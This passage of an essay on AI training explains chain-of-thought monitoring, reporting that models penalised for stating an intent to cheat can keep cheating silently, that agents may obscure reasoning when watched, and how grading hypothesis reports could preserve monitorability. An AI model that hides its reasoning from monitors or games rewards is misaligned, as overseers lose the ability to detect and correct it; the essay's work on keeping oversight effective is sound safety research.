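Developers train a model's outputs directly, so the model may learn to keep signs of misbehaviour out of them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on the safety uses of written reasoning, points out that reasoning not trained this way can still contain those signs, and an automated monitor can look for them. Researchers have found that penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat can teach it to keep cheating without mentioning the intention.

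In the failed-job case, the agent might write in its chain of thought, "The ticket settles it, but I should list a few other causes." An engineer who reads this knows that the agent isn't weighing the other causes. If a grader penalizes the sentence, training may stop the agent from writing it, but the agent may still list causes without weighing them.

In September 2026, OpenAI published its guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Graders can still penalise what a model does, such as exploiting a flaw in its test environment.

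OpenAI has a practical reason to protect the reasoning, because its safety measures rely on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that check both reasoning and actions for mistakes and unsafe behaviour. Earlier that year, OpenAI warned that evaluations could overestimate how safe agents were if the agents learned to obscure their reasoning when they knew someone was monitoring it.

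The rule against grading reasoning is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. Developers who intend to leave reasoning ungraded therefore have to check that their software isn't grading it, although the exposure doesn't by itself show that the models' reasoning became less honest.

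The objection applies to some of the feedback described earlier. If an agent writes in its chain of thought that the lock is still the most likely cause, and a reviewer gives that step −1, the developer is grading private reasoning. The objection doesn't apply to scores for actions, final lists or stated probabilities.

Rewarding an agent for considering a lock and punishing it for admitting that it cheated both favour text that looks right, because a grader who reads only the text can't tell whether the agent used what it wrote. A supporter of process feedback could fairly answer that the two are different, and rewarding the agent for considering a lock may well do less harm. Ríos-García and colleagues want reasoning to become a training target, so their proposal would still have to deal with this risk.

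### Grading a separate hypothesis report

A developer can instead ask the agent for a short report on its hypotheses before every test, and grade that report against the result without grading the chain of thought. A program would save each report before releasing the result.

| Part of the report | What the developer checks it against |
|---|---|
| Candidate causes | The cause that engineers later establish |
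| A probability for each cause, and one for "something else" | The same cause, using the Brier score |
| The expected result of the next test under each cause | The actual result, for whichever cause proves true |

Checking against outcomes removes the benefit of most of the easy tricks. An agent gets no credit for listing power cuts and sabotage if they never turn out to be the cause. After a refused login, a list of the credential, power cuts and sabotage contains the true cause 87% of the time, while a list of the credential, the lock and the deployment always contains it. The saved probabilities also rule out staged revisions, and the Brier score penalizes hedging.

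Scoring the predictions also exposes vague hypotheses, without needing a judge to recognise them. If the agent lists the lock and the credential separately, it can predict a 5% chance of a refused login under the lock and 90% under the credential. If it merges them into "the job couldn't reach its data", the best single prediction is 33%. On nights when one of the two is the cause, the average Brier penalty is 0.06 for the separate predictions and 0.22 for the merged one.

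This arrangement also saves work, since a program or an engineer can check a few numbers faster than a long trace. And because nobody has graded the chain of thought, a monitor can compare it with the report. If the agent concludes in its reasoning that the ticket settled the matter but gives the credential only 0.6 in its report, engineers should investigate. They shouldn't penalize the mismatch during training, because that would put pressure on the reasoning again.

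The developer can no longer reward a good line of thought directly. As with outcome feedback, an agent that copies the ticket can score as well as one that works through the logs, at least until the ticket proves misleading. The report is also a final output, and the models in the March study could shape their final outputs much more easily than their reasoning. A well-written report is therefore little evidence of careful thought, so the developer has to grade it by outcomes. For a scientific question that stays open for years, the developer may only be able to check how well the agent forecasts the next result.

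Training can change the reasoning even when only the report is graded, because reinforcement learning normally makes the whole successful response more likely, including the reasoning before the report. If reports with many alternatives score well, the chain of thought may start to resemble them.

A separate report also doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on what it reported. ABBEL partly solves this problem by deleting the agent's history and making it choose each action from a written belief. An experimenter could change a probability in the belief and see whether the next action changes. But when the agent has only the written belief to work from, that belief replaces much of the agent's private reasoning, and a developer who grades it is again rewarding the text that overseers need to trust.
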